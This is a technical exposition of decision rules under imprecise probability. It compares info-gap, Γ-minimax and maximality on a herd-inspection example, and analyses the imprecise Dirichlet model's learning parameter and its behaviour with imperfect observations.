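A tested animal gives a negative result with probability v = 0.999(1 − r) + 0.0001r, so the herd passes inspection with probability v^m. It passes and is also free of disease with probability 0.999^m (1 − r)^250. The expected loss is therefore

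L(m, r) = 1000(m − 1)² + 100,000(1 − v^m) + 10,000,000[v^m − 0.999^m (1 − r)^250].

The last column below uses r = 0.001479, a value that matters later:

| Animals tested | Expected loss if r = 0 | Expected loss if r = 0.001479 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3,093,800 |
| 1 | 100 | 3,075,200 |
| 5 | 16,500 | 3,021,300 |
| 10 | 82,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 11 | 101,100 | 3,002,000 |

Testing does little good here. An infected herd at this value of r usually contains one infected animal, and a sample of ten misses it 96% of the time. The cost of testing rises with the square of m, so testing all 250 animals would cost 62 million, six times as much as the outbreak.

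### Three rules

Let L_d be the loss from option d. This loss is a gamble, since its value depends on the unknown truth. Its upper expectation Ē_h(L_d) is the highest expected loss over M_h, the credal set at horizon h.

The info-gap rule starts from a limit L_c on the expected loss. For each option, the official finds the largest h at which the worst expected loss stays within the limit,

ĥ(d) = max { h : Ē_h(L_d) ≤ L_c },

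and she chooses the option for which this number is largest. Ben-Haim calls the rule robust-satisficing. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's term for meeting a requirement instead of seeking the best possible result.

Γ-minimax instead starts from h, and the official chooses the option with the smallest Ē_h(L_d). Γ is an older symbol for a set of distributions.

Maximality also starts from h, but compares the options in pairs. One option beats another if its expected loss is lower under every distribution in M_h, by at least some fixed positive amount. In symbols, d beats d′ if

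E̲_h(L_d′ − L_d) > 0.

Under maximality, the official keeps every option that no other option beats. Troffaes and Gosling trace the idea back at least to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares maximality with several other rules, including Γ-maximin, the version of Γ-minimax for rewards instead of losses.

Γ-minimax judges each option by its own worst distribution, while maximality compares two options under the same distribution. The difference matters because doubts about two gambles can partly cancel, which is also why Jack's two prizes were less uncertain together than apart.

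### The results

Troffaes and Gosling take M_h to be the vacuous model on [0, h]. For small h, the expected loss rises with r, so the worst expected loss from testing m animals is simply L(m, h). Their results include:

| Limit on expected loss | Info-gap choice | Largest h | Maximal choices at that h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 2 tests | 0.000207 | 1 to 2 tests |
| 1 million | 4 tests | 0.000426 | 1 to 4 tests |
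| 2 million | 6 tests | 0.000912 | 1 to 6 tests |
| 3 million | 10 tests | 0.001479 | 1 to 10 tests |
| 4 million | 13 tests | 0.002163 | 1 to 13 tests |

For example, testing ten animals keeps the expected loss within a limit of 3 million for every r up to 0.001479, and no other number of tests does so over a longer range. Testing ten animals is also the Γ-minimax choice when h is 0.001479.

At this h, maximality allows any number of tests from one to ten. One test is best if r = 0, and ten are best if r = 0.001479. Each number in between is a compromise that no single alternative beats over the whole range of r. Eleven tests are worse than ten throughout the range, so maximality rules them out.

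Troffaes and Gosling also try single beta priors with a standard deviation of 0.001. Means of 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0008 and 0.0016 lead to 2, 3, 6 and 10 tests respectively. The last prior gives an expected loss of almost exactly 3 million, in agreement with the info-gap result. They do not find this surprising, since a mean of 0.0016 is about as pessimistic as an h of 0.001479.

### Why "no tests" is missing

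Testing no animals is never a maximal choice in the study, but this is an artifact of the cost formula. The formula is 1000(m − 1)², where m is the number of animals tested, so testing none costs 1,000 and testing one costs nothing.

If r = 0, a single test still has an expected loss of 100, because a false alarm has probability 0.001 and leads to a cull with a loss of 100,000. Not testing has a loss of 1,000, which is 900 more. This difference grows as r rises, so one test is better than none at every h.

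Suppose instead that testing no animals is free. The expected loss of that option at r = 0 is then zero, and every other option costs at least 100. No other option can beat it across the whole of [0, h], so it is maximal for every h. It is also the Γ-minimax choice for h below about 0.000008. In the 2011 conference version, Troffaes and Gosling apply the formula only to one or more tests, but the reported result for no tests still includes the deficit of 900. The study therefore gives no reason to insist on testing at least one animal.

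### The two theorems

In the table, every info-gap choice is also a Γ-minimax choice and a maximal choice. Troffaes and Gosling prove that this holds for any finite list of options and any nested family. Their results would therefore cover the imprecise Dirichlet model if it is nested with h = 1/s, as the paper suggests.

Let L*(h) be the smallest worst expected loss that any option achieves at h:

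L*(h) = min over d of Ē_h(L_d).

Because the credal sets are nested, L* never falls as h rises.

By Theorem 1, the info-gap choices for the limit L_c are exactly the Γ-minimax choices for M_h if L_c equals L*(h) and L* has a positive right derivative at h. The second condition means that L* begins to rise immediately above h.

To see why, consider the values h′ at which each option's worst expected loss stays within the limit L_c. An option is an info-gap choice if its set of values contains every other option's set, so it must stay within the limit wherever at least one option does. At least one option does so exactly when L*(h′) ≤ L_c. Since L*(h) = L_c and L* is higher for every larger h′, these are the values from 0 to h. An option is therefore an info-gap choice exactly when it stays within the limit up to h, which means Ē_h(L_d) ≤ L_c. Since L_c is the smallest worst expected loss that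 any option achieves at h, only the Γ-minimax options satisfy this.

By Theorem 2, if the right derivative of L* is positive at every h′ from 0 to h, then every info-gap choice for a limit L*(h′), with h′ in this range, is maximal for M_h.

By Theorem 1, such a choice is Γ-minimax for M_h′. It is also maximal for M_h′, because if another option's expected loss were lower by at least δ under every distribution, its worst expected loss would be lower by at least δ too. It remains maximal for M_h, because M_h includes every distribution in M_h′ and another option would have to beat it under all of them.

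An official can therefore find maximal options by raising the limit step by step and recording each info-gap choice. This finds every maximal option in the herd problem, but it may miss some in other problems, because the theorem guarantees only that each recorded option is maximal.

The conference version required every option's worst expected loss to rise strictly with h. The later condition is easier to satisfy because it concerns only the minimum L*. In the herd problem, this later condition holds up to an h of about 0.009. Above that, the tests detect a heavily infected herd so often that a higher r no longer increases the expected loss. With 35 tests, the expected loss is at most about 7.2 million for any r.

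### When a worst-case loss jumps or stays flat

Troffaes and Gosling give a counterexample for each condition of Theorem 1. In one, the worst expected losses of two options jump at h = 1:

| | h up to 1 | h above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | h | 3 + h |
| Option 2 | 1 + h | 4 + h |

With a limit of 3, both options are acceptable up to h = 1 and neither is acceptable beyond it. The info-gap rule therefore treats them as equally good, although Option 1 has the smaller worst expected loss at every h. The theorem does not apply because L* jumps from 1 to just above 4 and never equals 3. If the loss from Option 2 is always 1 more than the loss from Option 1, Option 2 is not maximal, but it is still an info-gap choice. Troffaes and Gosling call this a technical limitation of info-gap theory.

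In the other counterexample, Option 1 has a worst expected loss of 0 up to h = 1 and h − 1 after that. Option 2 has a worst expected loss of 0 up to h = 2 and h − 2 after that. At h = 1, both losses are 0, so Γ-minimax cannot separate the options. With a limit of 0, the info-gap rule selects Option 2, which stays within the limit up to h = 2. Troffaes and Gosling think that any reasonable person would side with info-gap here.

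Letting officials cull a herd without testing it adds a flat loss to the herd problem, because culling costs exactly 100,000 for every r. When h is about 0.00004, testing one animal has the same worst expected loss as culling, so Γ-minimax gives a tie. With a limit of 100,000, the info-gap rule selects culling, because its cost stays within the limit for every h.

The extra option also shows how many maximal options an info-gap analysis can miss. At h = 0.001479, culling and every choice from 1 to 10 tests are maximal, because each of those choices of testing costs less than 100,000 if r = 0. But the info-gap rule selects one test for limits below 100,000 and culling for every limit in the results table, so it finds only two of the 11 maximal options. The extra option also has a far lower worst expected loss than the 3 million from ten tests, so the study's recommendations depend heavily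 on leaving it out. A government that wants to import animals has good reasons to leave it out, but the model's costs do not reflect those reasons.

### Is info-gap a form of maximin?

Ben-Haim has described info-gap theory as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, argues that the theory is a special case of the maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1945. Under maximin, one chooses the option whose worst outcome is best.

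In the proof, the decision-maker chooses a horizon as well as an action. Suppose an official picks a number of tests m and a horizon h, and an opponent then picks r from [0, h]. The official scores h if the expected loss at r is within the limit, and 0 otherwise. With a limit of 3 million, an official who picks ten tests and h = 0.001479 scores 0.001479. An official who picks ten tests and h = 0.002 scores 0, because the opponent can pick r = 0.002 and push the expected loss over the limit. The best score the official can guarantee is the largest acceptable h, so the maximin choice is also the info-gap choice.

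Troffaes and Gosling distinguish this from their own theorem, which keeps the original options and losses. This matters because the right choice of score can turn many rules into maximin, whereas Theorem 1 compares two rules for the same problem.

Ben-Haim (2010), in *Frequently Asked Questions about info-gap decision theory*, replies that the two rules can lead a person with the same beliefs to different decisions. In the herd example, suppose an official thinks that r could be as high as 0.001479 but wants an expected loss of at most 0.5 million. To minimize the worst expected loss, she would test ten animals. Under the info-gap rule, she would test two, because two tests keep the expected loss within 0.5 million up to r = 0.000207, while ten tests do so only up to 0.00018.

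This disagreement is consistent with Theorem 1, because L*(0.001479) is 3 million, not 0.5 million. An observer could explain the choice of two tests as Γ-minimax by supposing that the official believes r is at most 0.000207. Ben-Haim accepts that this explanation is always available afterwards, but objects that a person cannot adjust her own beliefs to make the worst case acceptable. In *Uncertainty, Probability and Robust Preferences*, Ben-Haim (2011) calls the two approaches "opposite sides of the same coin". One requires a known set of possibilities and the other a known limit on losses.

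Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, but the choice of input does matter in practice, as Ben-Haim argues. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012) gives the example of a regulator that requires the probability of failure to be less than one in a million per year. A company can know this limit without knowing how wrong its models might be.

It is less clear that the official in the example should test only two animals. Within any plausible range, say r up to 0.01, every r that is acceptable with ten tests is also acceptable with two, so two tests are at least as likely to meet the limit under any distribution on that range. This is a simple case of what Ben-Haim calls a proxy theorem, in which greater robustness implies a greater probability of success. But if r is 0.001479, testing two animals costs about 59,000 more than testing ten. The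 info-gap choice makes sense if every breach of the limit is equally bad, as when a fixed budget runs out, but less sense if larger breaches are worse.

### Dependence on the starting point

Sniedovich's other criticism is that an info-gap analysis examines only the surroundings of an initial estimate, which may be a wild guess. In one of his examples, an investor divides one unit of money between two securities and needs a return of at least 10. The estimated returns per unit are 16 and 14, and the nested sets are circles around this pair of numbers. The most robust choice is to put 60% in the first security, which keeps the total return acceptable for any pair within 7.2 of the estimate. If the estimates are 12 and 18 instead, the most robust share falls to 20%. Sniedovich asks why, under severe uncertainty, anyone should trust the result from one estimate over the result from another.

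Ben-Haim answers that the nested sets usually grow without limit, so the analysis is not local. The estimate influences the choice but need not be assumed correct, since the analysis measures how wrong it can be before the result becomes unacceptable. Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, rejects this answer because once an option gives an unacceptable result somewhere in a set, larger sets have no effect on its robustness. Sniedovich calls the region outside the sets that affect robustness a "No Man's Land" and equates the method with the "radius of stability", a measure from around 1960 for small errors in an estimate.

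This rejoinder succeeds. In the herd problem with a limit of 3 million, ten tests remain the choice whether r could be at most 0.002 or anything up to 1. Sniedovich also pictures an option that is acceptable over a slightly larger region near the estimate but a much smaller region in total. Two tests are such an option when the limit is 0.5 million. They are preferable to ten near r = 0, but ten tests become acceptable again for every r above about 0.29, because they almost always reveal a heavily infected herd, while two tests become acceptable again only when r reaches about 0.80.

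How serious this is depends on the evidence for the starting point. Imported herds must have valid health documents, so officials have good reason to concentrate on small values of r. Sniedovich would reply that uncertainty is not severe when an estimate is so well founded. But officials can know that r is small without knowing whether it is 0.0001 or 0.001, and the difference changes the number of tests.

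The choice of tests also depends less on the starting point than the choice of investments does. Suppose the official starts from r = 0.001 and considers intervals from 0.001 − h to 0.001 + h. With a limit of 3 million, ten tests are still the most robust choice and remain acceptable up to r = 0.001479. Only the index changes, from 0.001479 to 0.000479. The choice stays the same because, for small r, the worst case is always the upper end of the interval. In the investment problem, the worst case can lie in different directions for different portfolios, so moving the centre changes their order.

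## The imprecise Dirichlet model

The imprecise Dirichlet model (IDM) is for people who start with almost no information and then collect data. It limits the strength s of the priors to avoid belief inertia, and leaves their means free. Walley introduced it in 1996 with two questions about a closed bag of coloured marbles. What is the probability that the first marble will be red? If the first six are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, what is the probability that a later marble will be red?

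Walley wanted a method that could answer both questions, and whose answers did not depend on how a person lists the colours.

### The Dirichlet distribution

Suppose the marbles come in K colours with unknown proportions θ₁, …, θ_K, which add up to 1. After each draw, the person returns the marble and shakes the bag, so that every draw has the same chance θ_k of producing colour k. A Dirichlet distribution over these proportions, written Dir(st), has a density proportional to

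θ₁^(st₁ − 1) × … × θ_K^(st_K − 1).

The numbers t₁, …, t_K are positive and add up to 1. Each t_k is the mean of θ_k, so it is also the probability that the first marble has colour k. The variance of θ_k is t_k(1 − t_k)/(s + 1), so a larger strength s concentrates the distribution more closely around these means. With two colours, the Dirichlet distribution is the beta distribution from the coin examples.

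If colour k appears a_k times in n draws, a particular sequence with these counts has probability θ₁^a₁ × … × θ_K^a_K. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the density by this number raises each exponent by a_k. The result is another Dirichlet distribution, with strength n + s and means

(a_k + st_k)/(n + s).

This is the probability that the next marble has colour k. The order of the draws makes no difference, because only the counts enter the formula.

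Statisticians have proposed several Dirichlet priors to represent ignorance about the bag. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, compares four that give every colour the same mean, 1/K, but differ in strength. After the six draws, they give red these probabilities:

| Prior | Strength s | List: red, other | List: red, blue, green | List of ten colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
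| Perks | 1 | 0.214 | 0.190 | 0.157 |
| Jeffreys | K/2 | 0.214 | 0.200 | 0.136 |
| Bayes–Laplace | K | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.125 |

Under the last three priors, the answer depends on the list of colours. Haldane's prior avoids this, but its density has an infinite total area, so it is not a probability distribution. It also follows the data too closely. After a single blue marble, it gives blue a probability of 1 on the next draw.

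### From one prior to a set

The IDM consists of every Dirichlet prior with the same s:

M = { Dir(st) : every t_k > 0, t₁ + … + t_K = 1 }.

Before any draw, the probability of red is t_red, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1. After red has appeared a times in n draws, each prior gives it the probability (a + st_red)/(n + s). This number rises with t_red, so its bounds come from letting t_red approach 0 and 1:

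[ a/(n + s), (a + s)/(n + s) ].

The lower bound is the proportion of red after adding s draws to the record, none of them red. The upper bound is the proportion if all s added draws are red. The imprecision, which is the difference between the bounds, is s/(n + s) for every colour, however often it has appeared.

For s = 2, Walley's sequence gives the following intervals:

| Draws so far | Latest colour | Red on the next draw | Blue on the next draw |
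|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 1 | Blue | [0, 0.67] | [0.33, 1] |
| 2 | Green | [0, 0.50] | [0.25, 0.75] |
| 3 | Blue | [0, 0.40] | [0.40, 0.80] |
| 4 | Blue | [0, 0.33] | [0.50, 0.83] |
| 5 | Green | [0, 0.29] | [0.43, 0.71] |
| 6 | Red | [0.125, 0.375] | [0.375, 0.625] |

The interval for red shrinks from [0, 1] to [1/8, 3/8]. Under the betting interpretation, a person would pay up to 12.5 cents for a bet that pays one euro if the next marble is red, and would sell the same bet for anything over 37.5 cents. Yellow has not appeared, so its interval is [0, 1/4].

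The IDM also distinguishes ignorance from balanced evidence. If the categories are "red" and "other", a single prior with equal means gives red a probability of 1/2 both before any draw and after 100 red marbles and 100 others. With s = 2, the IDM's interval for red shrinks from [0, 1] to about [0.495, 0.505] over the same draws.

To find the lower or upper expectation of another gamble on the next draw, one gives the s extra draws the worst or best payoff, respectively. Suppose a bet pays 10 euros for red, 5 for green and nothing for blue. The six observed draws would have paid 20 euros in total. With s = 2, the lower expectation is 20/8 = 2.50 euros, and the upper expectation is (20 + 2 × 10)/8 = 5 euros.

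These are the bounds of a linear-vacuous mixture that gives weight n/(n + s) to the observed proportions and ε = s/(n + s) to the vacuous part. Here ε falls from 1 to 1/4 over the six draws, whereas it could never fall in the earlier linear-vacuous mixture. The IDM has a vacuous part for each single draw but limits how one draw may depend on another.

A real bag holds a finite number of marbles, and a person might not put back the ones they draw. Bernard describes a version of the model, which he developed with Walley in 1999, that does not use unknown chances. It assumes only that all orders of the same colours are equally probable, and it gives the same predictions.

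### Merging and splitting colours

The IDM satisfies the embedding principle because merging colours leaves s unchanged. If θ_red, θ_blue and θ_green have a Dirichlet distribution, then so do θ_red and the combined proportion θ_blue + θ_green. The mean of the combined category is t_blue + t_green, and the total strength is still s. An IDM for three colours therefore becomes an IDM for "red, other" in which t_red can still take any value between 0 and 1. On either list, red has the interval [0, 1] before the first draw and [1/8, 3/8] after the six draws.

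Merging colours also preserves the strength of a single Dirichlet prior, but a rule for choosing priors may set a different strength or mean for each list of colours. A uniform density over the proportions of red, blue and green has s = 3 and gives red a mean of 1/3. Merging blue and green leaves s and red's mean unchanged, but a uniform density chosen directly for "red, other" has s = 2 and gives red a mean of 1/2. The IDM would also be inconsistent between lists if a person let s depend on the number of colours.

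The symmetry principle holds too, since swapping two colours only swaps their means, and the set already contains every combination of means.

A model can satisfy the embedding principle before any draws and still depend on the list of colours afterwards. *New Prior Near-ignorance Models on the Simplex* (Mangili and Benavoli, 2013) constructs such a model from a different family of distributions. For a colour seen a times in n draws, the lower probability is (a − 1/2)/n, or 0 if a = 0, and the upper probability is (a + m/2)/n, capped at 1, where m is the number of other colours seen. After Walley's six draws, red has the interval [1/12, 1/3]. If the person had recorded blue and green as a single category, the interval would be [1/12, 1/4]. Before the first draw, both descriptions give [0, 1]. Walley's invariance principle requires that predictions from the data not depend on the description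 either, and the IDM meets this stronger requirement.

### What near-ignorance leaves out

Near-ignorance means that a set of priors gives vacuous bounds for some functions of the unknown chances but not for all. The IDM is vacuous about the colour of the next marble, but not about the composition of the bag. The table compares its bounds before the first draw, for s = 2, with those of the set of all priors over the proportions:

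| Gamble or event | IDM | All priors |
|---|---|---|
| The first marble is red | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| The first five marbles are all red | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| At most 40% of the marbles are red | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Between 40% and 60% are red | [0, 0.2] | [0, 1] |
| The first marble is red and the second green | [0, 1/6] | [0, 1/4] |

The last row is about the product θ_red θ_green, since this is the chance of drawing red and then green. The product of two proportions cannot exceed 1/4, which it reaches when both are 1/2, so [0, 1/4] is the vacuous interval. Under a prior in the IDM, the first marble is red with probability t_red, and the second is then green with probability st_green/(s + 1). The expectation is therefore

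E(θ_red θ_green) = s t_red t_green/(s + 1).

This expectation is largest when both means are 1/2. If other colours are possible, it only approaches that value as both means approach 1/2. In both cases the upper expectation is s/(4(s + 1)), which is 1/6 for s = 2.

The formula also shows why the IDM can learn. If the first marble is green, the probability of red on the second draw is st_red/(s + 1), which is below 2/3 for every prior in the set. With t_red = 0.999, one green marble lowers the probability of red from 0.999 to 0.666. The IDM excludes priors that assign probability 1 to particular proportions, which no data would change, because their strength is infinite.

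The drawback of the IDM is that it implies a definite opinion about the bag. With s = 2, the probability that between 40% and 60% of the marbles are red is at most 0.2. A person who has never seen a marble from the bag would therefore pay up to 80 cents for a bet that returns a euro if the proportion lies outside this range, despite having no evidence to support doing so. The IDM represents ignorance about the next marble well, but it represents ignorance about the proportions poorly.

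### When observations can be mistaken

Mistakes in recording the colours can stop the IDM from learning, however rare they are. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, consider a process with two steps. The bag produces a marble according to the unknown proportions, and an observer then records its colour, with known probabilities of error. The aim is to predict the true colour of the next marble. Three results determine what the IDM can learn:

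- If every true colour could produce every recorded colour, each colour keeps the interval [0, 1], whatever the data.
- The upper probability of red falls below 1 exactly when the record includes a colour that a red marble could not have produced.
- The lower probability of red rises above 0 exactly when the record includes a colour that only a red marble could have produced.

Suppose an observer sometimes records a red marble as green but makes no other mistakes. A recorded red then raises the lower probability of red above zero, and a recorded blue reduces the upper probability of red. A recorded green does neither, because the marble might have been either red or green.

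In Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani's example, there are two colours, s = 2, and the observer records red twice. Without errors, the interval for red on the next draw is [0.5, 1]. With any positive probability of error, however small, it is [0, 1]. The cause is visible in the predictions from individual priors, here with an error probability of 1%:

| Prior mean of red | Probability of red without errors | Probability of red with 1% errors |
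|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.747 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.482 |
| 0.0001 | 0.500 | 0.124 |
| 0.000001 | 0.500 | 0.002 |

Under the last prior, it is much more probable that the observer made two mistakes than that the bag contains many red marbles. If mistakes are impossible, the probabilities must change even under this prior, because two red marbles cannot come from a bag that has none.

With more data, the intervals stay vacuous, but the priors responsible are more extreme. In a second example with two categories, the observer records the first 12 times and the second 23 times, with an error probability of 20%. The prediction for the first category appears to be about 0.34 until the category's prior mean exceeds 0.99999, and then it climbs to 1. The intervals also remain vacuous if the person is uncertain about the error probability and describes that uncertainty with any continuous density.

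In 2009, Piatti and colleagues showed that the problem extends beyond Dirichlet priors. If any near-ignorance set of priors is vacuous about a continuous function of the chances, and the probability of the data is continuous in the chances and positive for all of them, the bounds on that function are still vacuous after the update. Their main example is a medical test that sometimes gives false positives and false negatives. Any sequence of results is then possible whether nobody in the population is ill or everybody is, so near-ignorance about the proportion who are ill remains after any number of tests.

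The animal tests in the inspection problem also give both false positives and false negatives. An official who used the IDM for the infection probability and allowed for these errors could still say only that the next animal's probability of infection is somewhere from 0 to 1, even after testing thousands of others.

### Possible ways out

One response is to predict the recorded colour instead of the true one. If the error probability is ε for both colours, the chance of recording red lies between ε and 1 − ε. Piatti and colleagues show that, under priors consistent with this restriction, the predicted probability of recording red stays at [ε, 1 − ε] whatever the data.

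Applying the ordinary IDM to the records and then correcting for errors gives worse results. Suppose the observer records no red in ten draws, with ε = 0.2 and s = 2. The IDM gives a recorded red an upper probability of 2/12. Correcting for errors then gives a true red an upper probability of (2/12 − 0.2)/0.6, or about −0.06, which is impossible.

Most people who use the IDM treat the records as correct. Piatti and colleagues consider this hard to justify in theory but acknowledge that it has produced useful results. When errors are rare, many single priors give almost the same answer with and without them, as in the first two rows of the table. For the IDM as a whole, however, assuming perfect records can change the answer completely, so users cannot defend the assumption as a small simplification.

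Removing the extreme priors restores learning. If each colour in the example must have a prior mean of at least 0.01, the interval after two recorded reds is about [0.48, 0.995], close to the answer without errors. But the interval before the first draw is [0.01, 0.99], so the model is no longer vacuous about the next marble. The restriction also violates the embedding principle. On a list of eleven colours, the other ten need a combined mean of at least 0.1, which lowers the upper probability of red from 0.99 to 0.9. Piatti and colleagues suggest a similar restriction, based on distance from the extreme priors, and admit that justifying it is the main problem.

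Cattaneo, in *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities*, changes the updating rule instead. In his example, seven of nine trials succeed and s = 1, so the lower probability of another success is 0.7. Allowing for any error at all reduces it to 0. Cattaneo keeps only the priors that made the data at least 1% as probable as the best-fitting prior did. The lower probability is then 0.701 without errors, 0.704 with 1% errors and 0.727 with 10% errors.

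This works because the troublesome priors are the ones that gave the data the lowest probability. Like the similar rule for the vacuous model, this rule may produce new prices that are not coherent with the old ones. If the person updates in several steps, the order of the data can also affect the result. Because the rule lets a person learn even when starting from the vacuous model, someone who accepts it has little need for a near-ignorance prior.

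Cattaneo's example also shows that the IDM needs more than coherence to learn when there are no errors. As t approaches 0 or 1, the probability of a record with both successes and failures approaches zero, so its lower probability is zero. Vacuous bounds after observing such a record are therefore coherent with the earlier prices. The lower probability of 0.7 comes from the convention of updating every prior that gave the data a positive probability.

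Serafín Moral proposed that a model should learn regardless of how the unknown quantity is related to the data. Mangili and Benavoli note that this requirement is incompatible with near-ignorance. Andrés Masegosa and Moral later developed other models for learning from very weak prior beliefs. *Comments on “Imprecise probability models for learning multinomial distributions from data”* (Zaffalon and Corani, 2014) discusses how these models perform in classification experiments.

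### Four requirements and other distributions

Alessio Benavoli and Marco Zaffalon have proposed four requirements for a model of prior ignorance: invariance, near-ignorance, learning and convergence. Invariance means that the bounds should not change under certain changes of description, such as moving the zero point of a scale. Benavoli and Zaffalon (2011), in *A discussion on learning and prior ignorance for sets of priors*, define the other three exactly and also require coherence:

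- **Near-ignorance:** for a chosen class of gambles, the lower and upper expectations before any data are the smallest and largest possible values.
- **Learning:** for every uncertain gamble in a class that includes these, enough data change at least one of the bounds. For the gambles in the first class, a single observation must do so.
- **Convergence:** as observations accumulate, the bounds approach the expectations that a flat prior on a standard scale would give, so the choice of priors ceases to matter.

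When observations are perfect, the IDM is vacuous about each colour before the first draw, yet data can still narrow its bounds. With s = 2, one blue marble reduces the upper probability of red from 1 to 2/3, and both bounds approach the observed proportion as n grows.

The same approach works for many other standard distributions. If a prior has mean y₀ and strength n₀, and n observations have average ȳ, the updated mean is

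(n₀y₀ + nȳ)/(n₀ + n).

Near-ignorance requires the prior mean y₀ to range over all its possible values. Benavoli and Zaffalon prove that learning and convergence then require limits on both the prior strength n₀ and the product n₀|y₀|. For a proportion, y₀ is between 0 and 1, so limiting n₀ also limits the product.

For a quantity with no bounds, the prior's strength must fall as its mean moves away from zero. Suppose 100 measurements with normally distributed errors of variance 1 have an average of 20. A prior with a mean of one million and a strength of 1 gives an updated mean of about 9,900, and priors with larger means give still larger values. If the strength times the absolute value of the prior mean, n₀|y₀|, can be at most 5, a prior with a mean of one million has a strength of at most 0.000005. When all the strengths are small, the updated mean lies between about 19.95 and 20.05.

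In *The Geometry of Imprecise Inference*, Bickis lists several such extensions and describes their common difficulty, which is finding a set of priors large enough to be nearly vacuous but small enough to allow learning.

The normal model can also learn from imperfect observations. Benavoli and Zaffalon show that, under some regularity conditions, their sets of priors can combine near-ignorance with learning and convergence from such observations only if the possible means cover the whole real line. This combination fails for proportions because they have limits at 0 and 1, and priors can concentrate near either limit without losing strength. Counts, such as the number of accidents in a month, have a minimum of zero but no maximum. With imperfect observations, the lower bound on their mean stays at zero, but the upper bound can still fall.

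## How the learning parameter sets the degree of imprecision

Two people can watch the same draws from a bag, both use the imprecise Dirichlet model, and still report different intervals, because each has to choose a value for s. If red has appeared a times in n draws, the interval for red on the next draw is

[ a/(n + s), (a + s)/(n + s) ].

Raising s increases the denominator of the lower bound and leaves the numerator alone, so the lower bound falls unless it is already 0. The upper bound equals 1 − (n − a)/(n + s). The fraction in this expression shrinks as s grows, so the upper bound rises unless it is already 1. The width, s/(n + s), therefore rises with s whenever there are any data. For one red marble in six draws:

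| s | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.688 | 0.625 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.953 | 0.943 |

Each interval contains all the intervals above it. Bernard notes that as s approaches 0, the model approaches Haldane's prior, whose estimates equal the observed proportions, and that as s grows without limit, the model becomes vacuous and learns nothing from the data.

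Before the first draw, the interval is [0, 1] whatever s is. The parameter therefore measures how slowly the interval narrows as draws accumulate, not how ignorant a person is about the first marble. Bernard points out that s is the number of draws needed to halve the imprecision (two if s = 2, ten if s = 10), since the interval's width after s draws is s/(s + s) = 1/2.

### A mixture of frequencies and the vacuous model

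Under a single Dirichlet prior, the probability that the next marble has colour k is a weighted average of the observed proportion and the prior mean:

(a_k + st_k)/(n + s) = [n/(n + s)] × (a_k/n) + [s/(n + s)] × t_k.

*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) uses this formula to explain s to engineers. The data and the prior have equal weight when n = s, and the data dominate when n is much larger than s.

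In the IDM, the means t₁, …, t_K can form any distribution that gives every colour a positive probability, so the bounds for the next draw are those of a linear-vacuous mixture with ε = s/(n + s). Coolen and Augustin (2005), in *Learning from multinomial data*, credit this interpretation to Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman, who commented on Walley's 1996 paper.

Linear-vacuous mixtures with the same centre are nested, and ε rises with s for a fixed record, so the predictive sets are nested too. As s increases from zero, they expand from the precise distribution at the observed frequencies towards the vacuous model. The ranges of expected values for any gamble on the next draw are therefore also nested. After Walley's six draws (three blue, two green and one red), the bet that pays 10 euros for red and 5 for green has an expected value between 2.86 and 4.29 euros when s = 1, between 2.50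 and 5 when s = 2, and between 1.25 and 7.50 when s = 10.

One reason for ε to fall with n in exactly this way is that a person who learns that the next marble is not blue should arguably be able to ignore the blue marbles in the record. With s = 2, the six draws give ε = 1/4. Updating the mixture on "not blue" raises ε to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4. Removing the blue marbles from the record leaves three draws, and 2/(3 + 2) is also 0.4. Both methods give red the interval [0.2, 0.6], whereas they would disagree if ε stayed at 1/4 for every n. Agreement between the two methods is called specificity. De Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur (2007) show in *Representation insensitivity in immediate prediction under exchangeability* that among predictive rules of this mixing type, only those of the IDM have this property.

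The width also depends only on s and n, so it does not reflect the variety of colours in the record, which many people would consider relevant. With s = 2, a colour that has not yet appeared has the interval [0, 1/4] after six draws, whether the six marbles were all blue or all different. Coolen and Augustin propose a model without s, in which the upper probability of a colour nobody has thought of is 1/6 if the marbles were all blue and 1 if they were all different. However, their model's results can depend on how a person describes the colours, which Walley designed the IDM to avoid.

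### Does the horizon rise or fall with s?

Troffaes and Gosling give the IDM as an example of a nested family "with h = 1/s", where s has its usual meaning, the total strength of the prior. A horizon of uncertainty must increase as the intervals widen, but this index decreases. For one red marble in six draws, h = 0.1 corresponds to s = 10 and the interval [0.063, 0.688], while h = 1 corresponds to s = 1 and the narrower interval [0.143, 0.286]. The horizon therefore has to rise with s, and the simplest choice is h = s. This agrees with Bernard's two limits, since the model is precise at s = 0 and vacuous when s is infinite.

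The info-gap rule ranks options by the largest horizon h at which they are acceptable, so it matters whether h rises or falls as s increases. Suppose a person loses one euro if the next marble is red and will accept an expected loss of at most 0.30 euros. After one red in six draws, the worst expected loss is (1 + s)/(6 + s), which stays within the limit until s reaches about 1.14. If h = s, the largest acceptable horizon is about 1.14. If h = 1/s, the loss is acceptable for every h from 0.875 upwards, so there is no largest acceptable horizon and the rule cannot rank this option against others.

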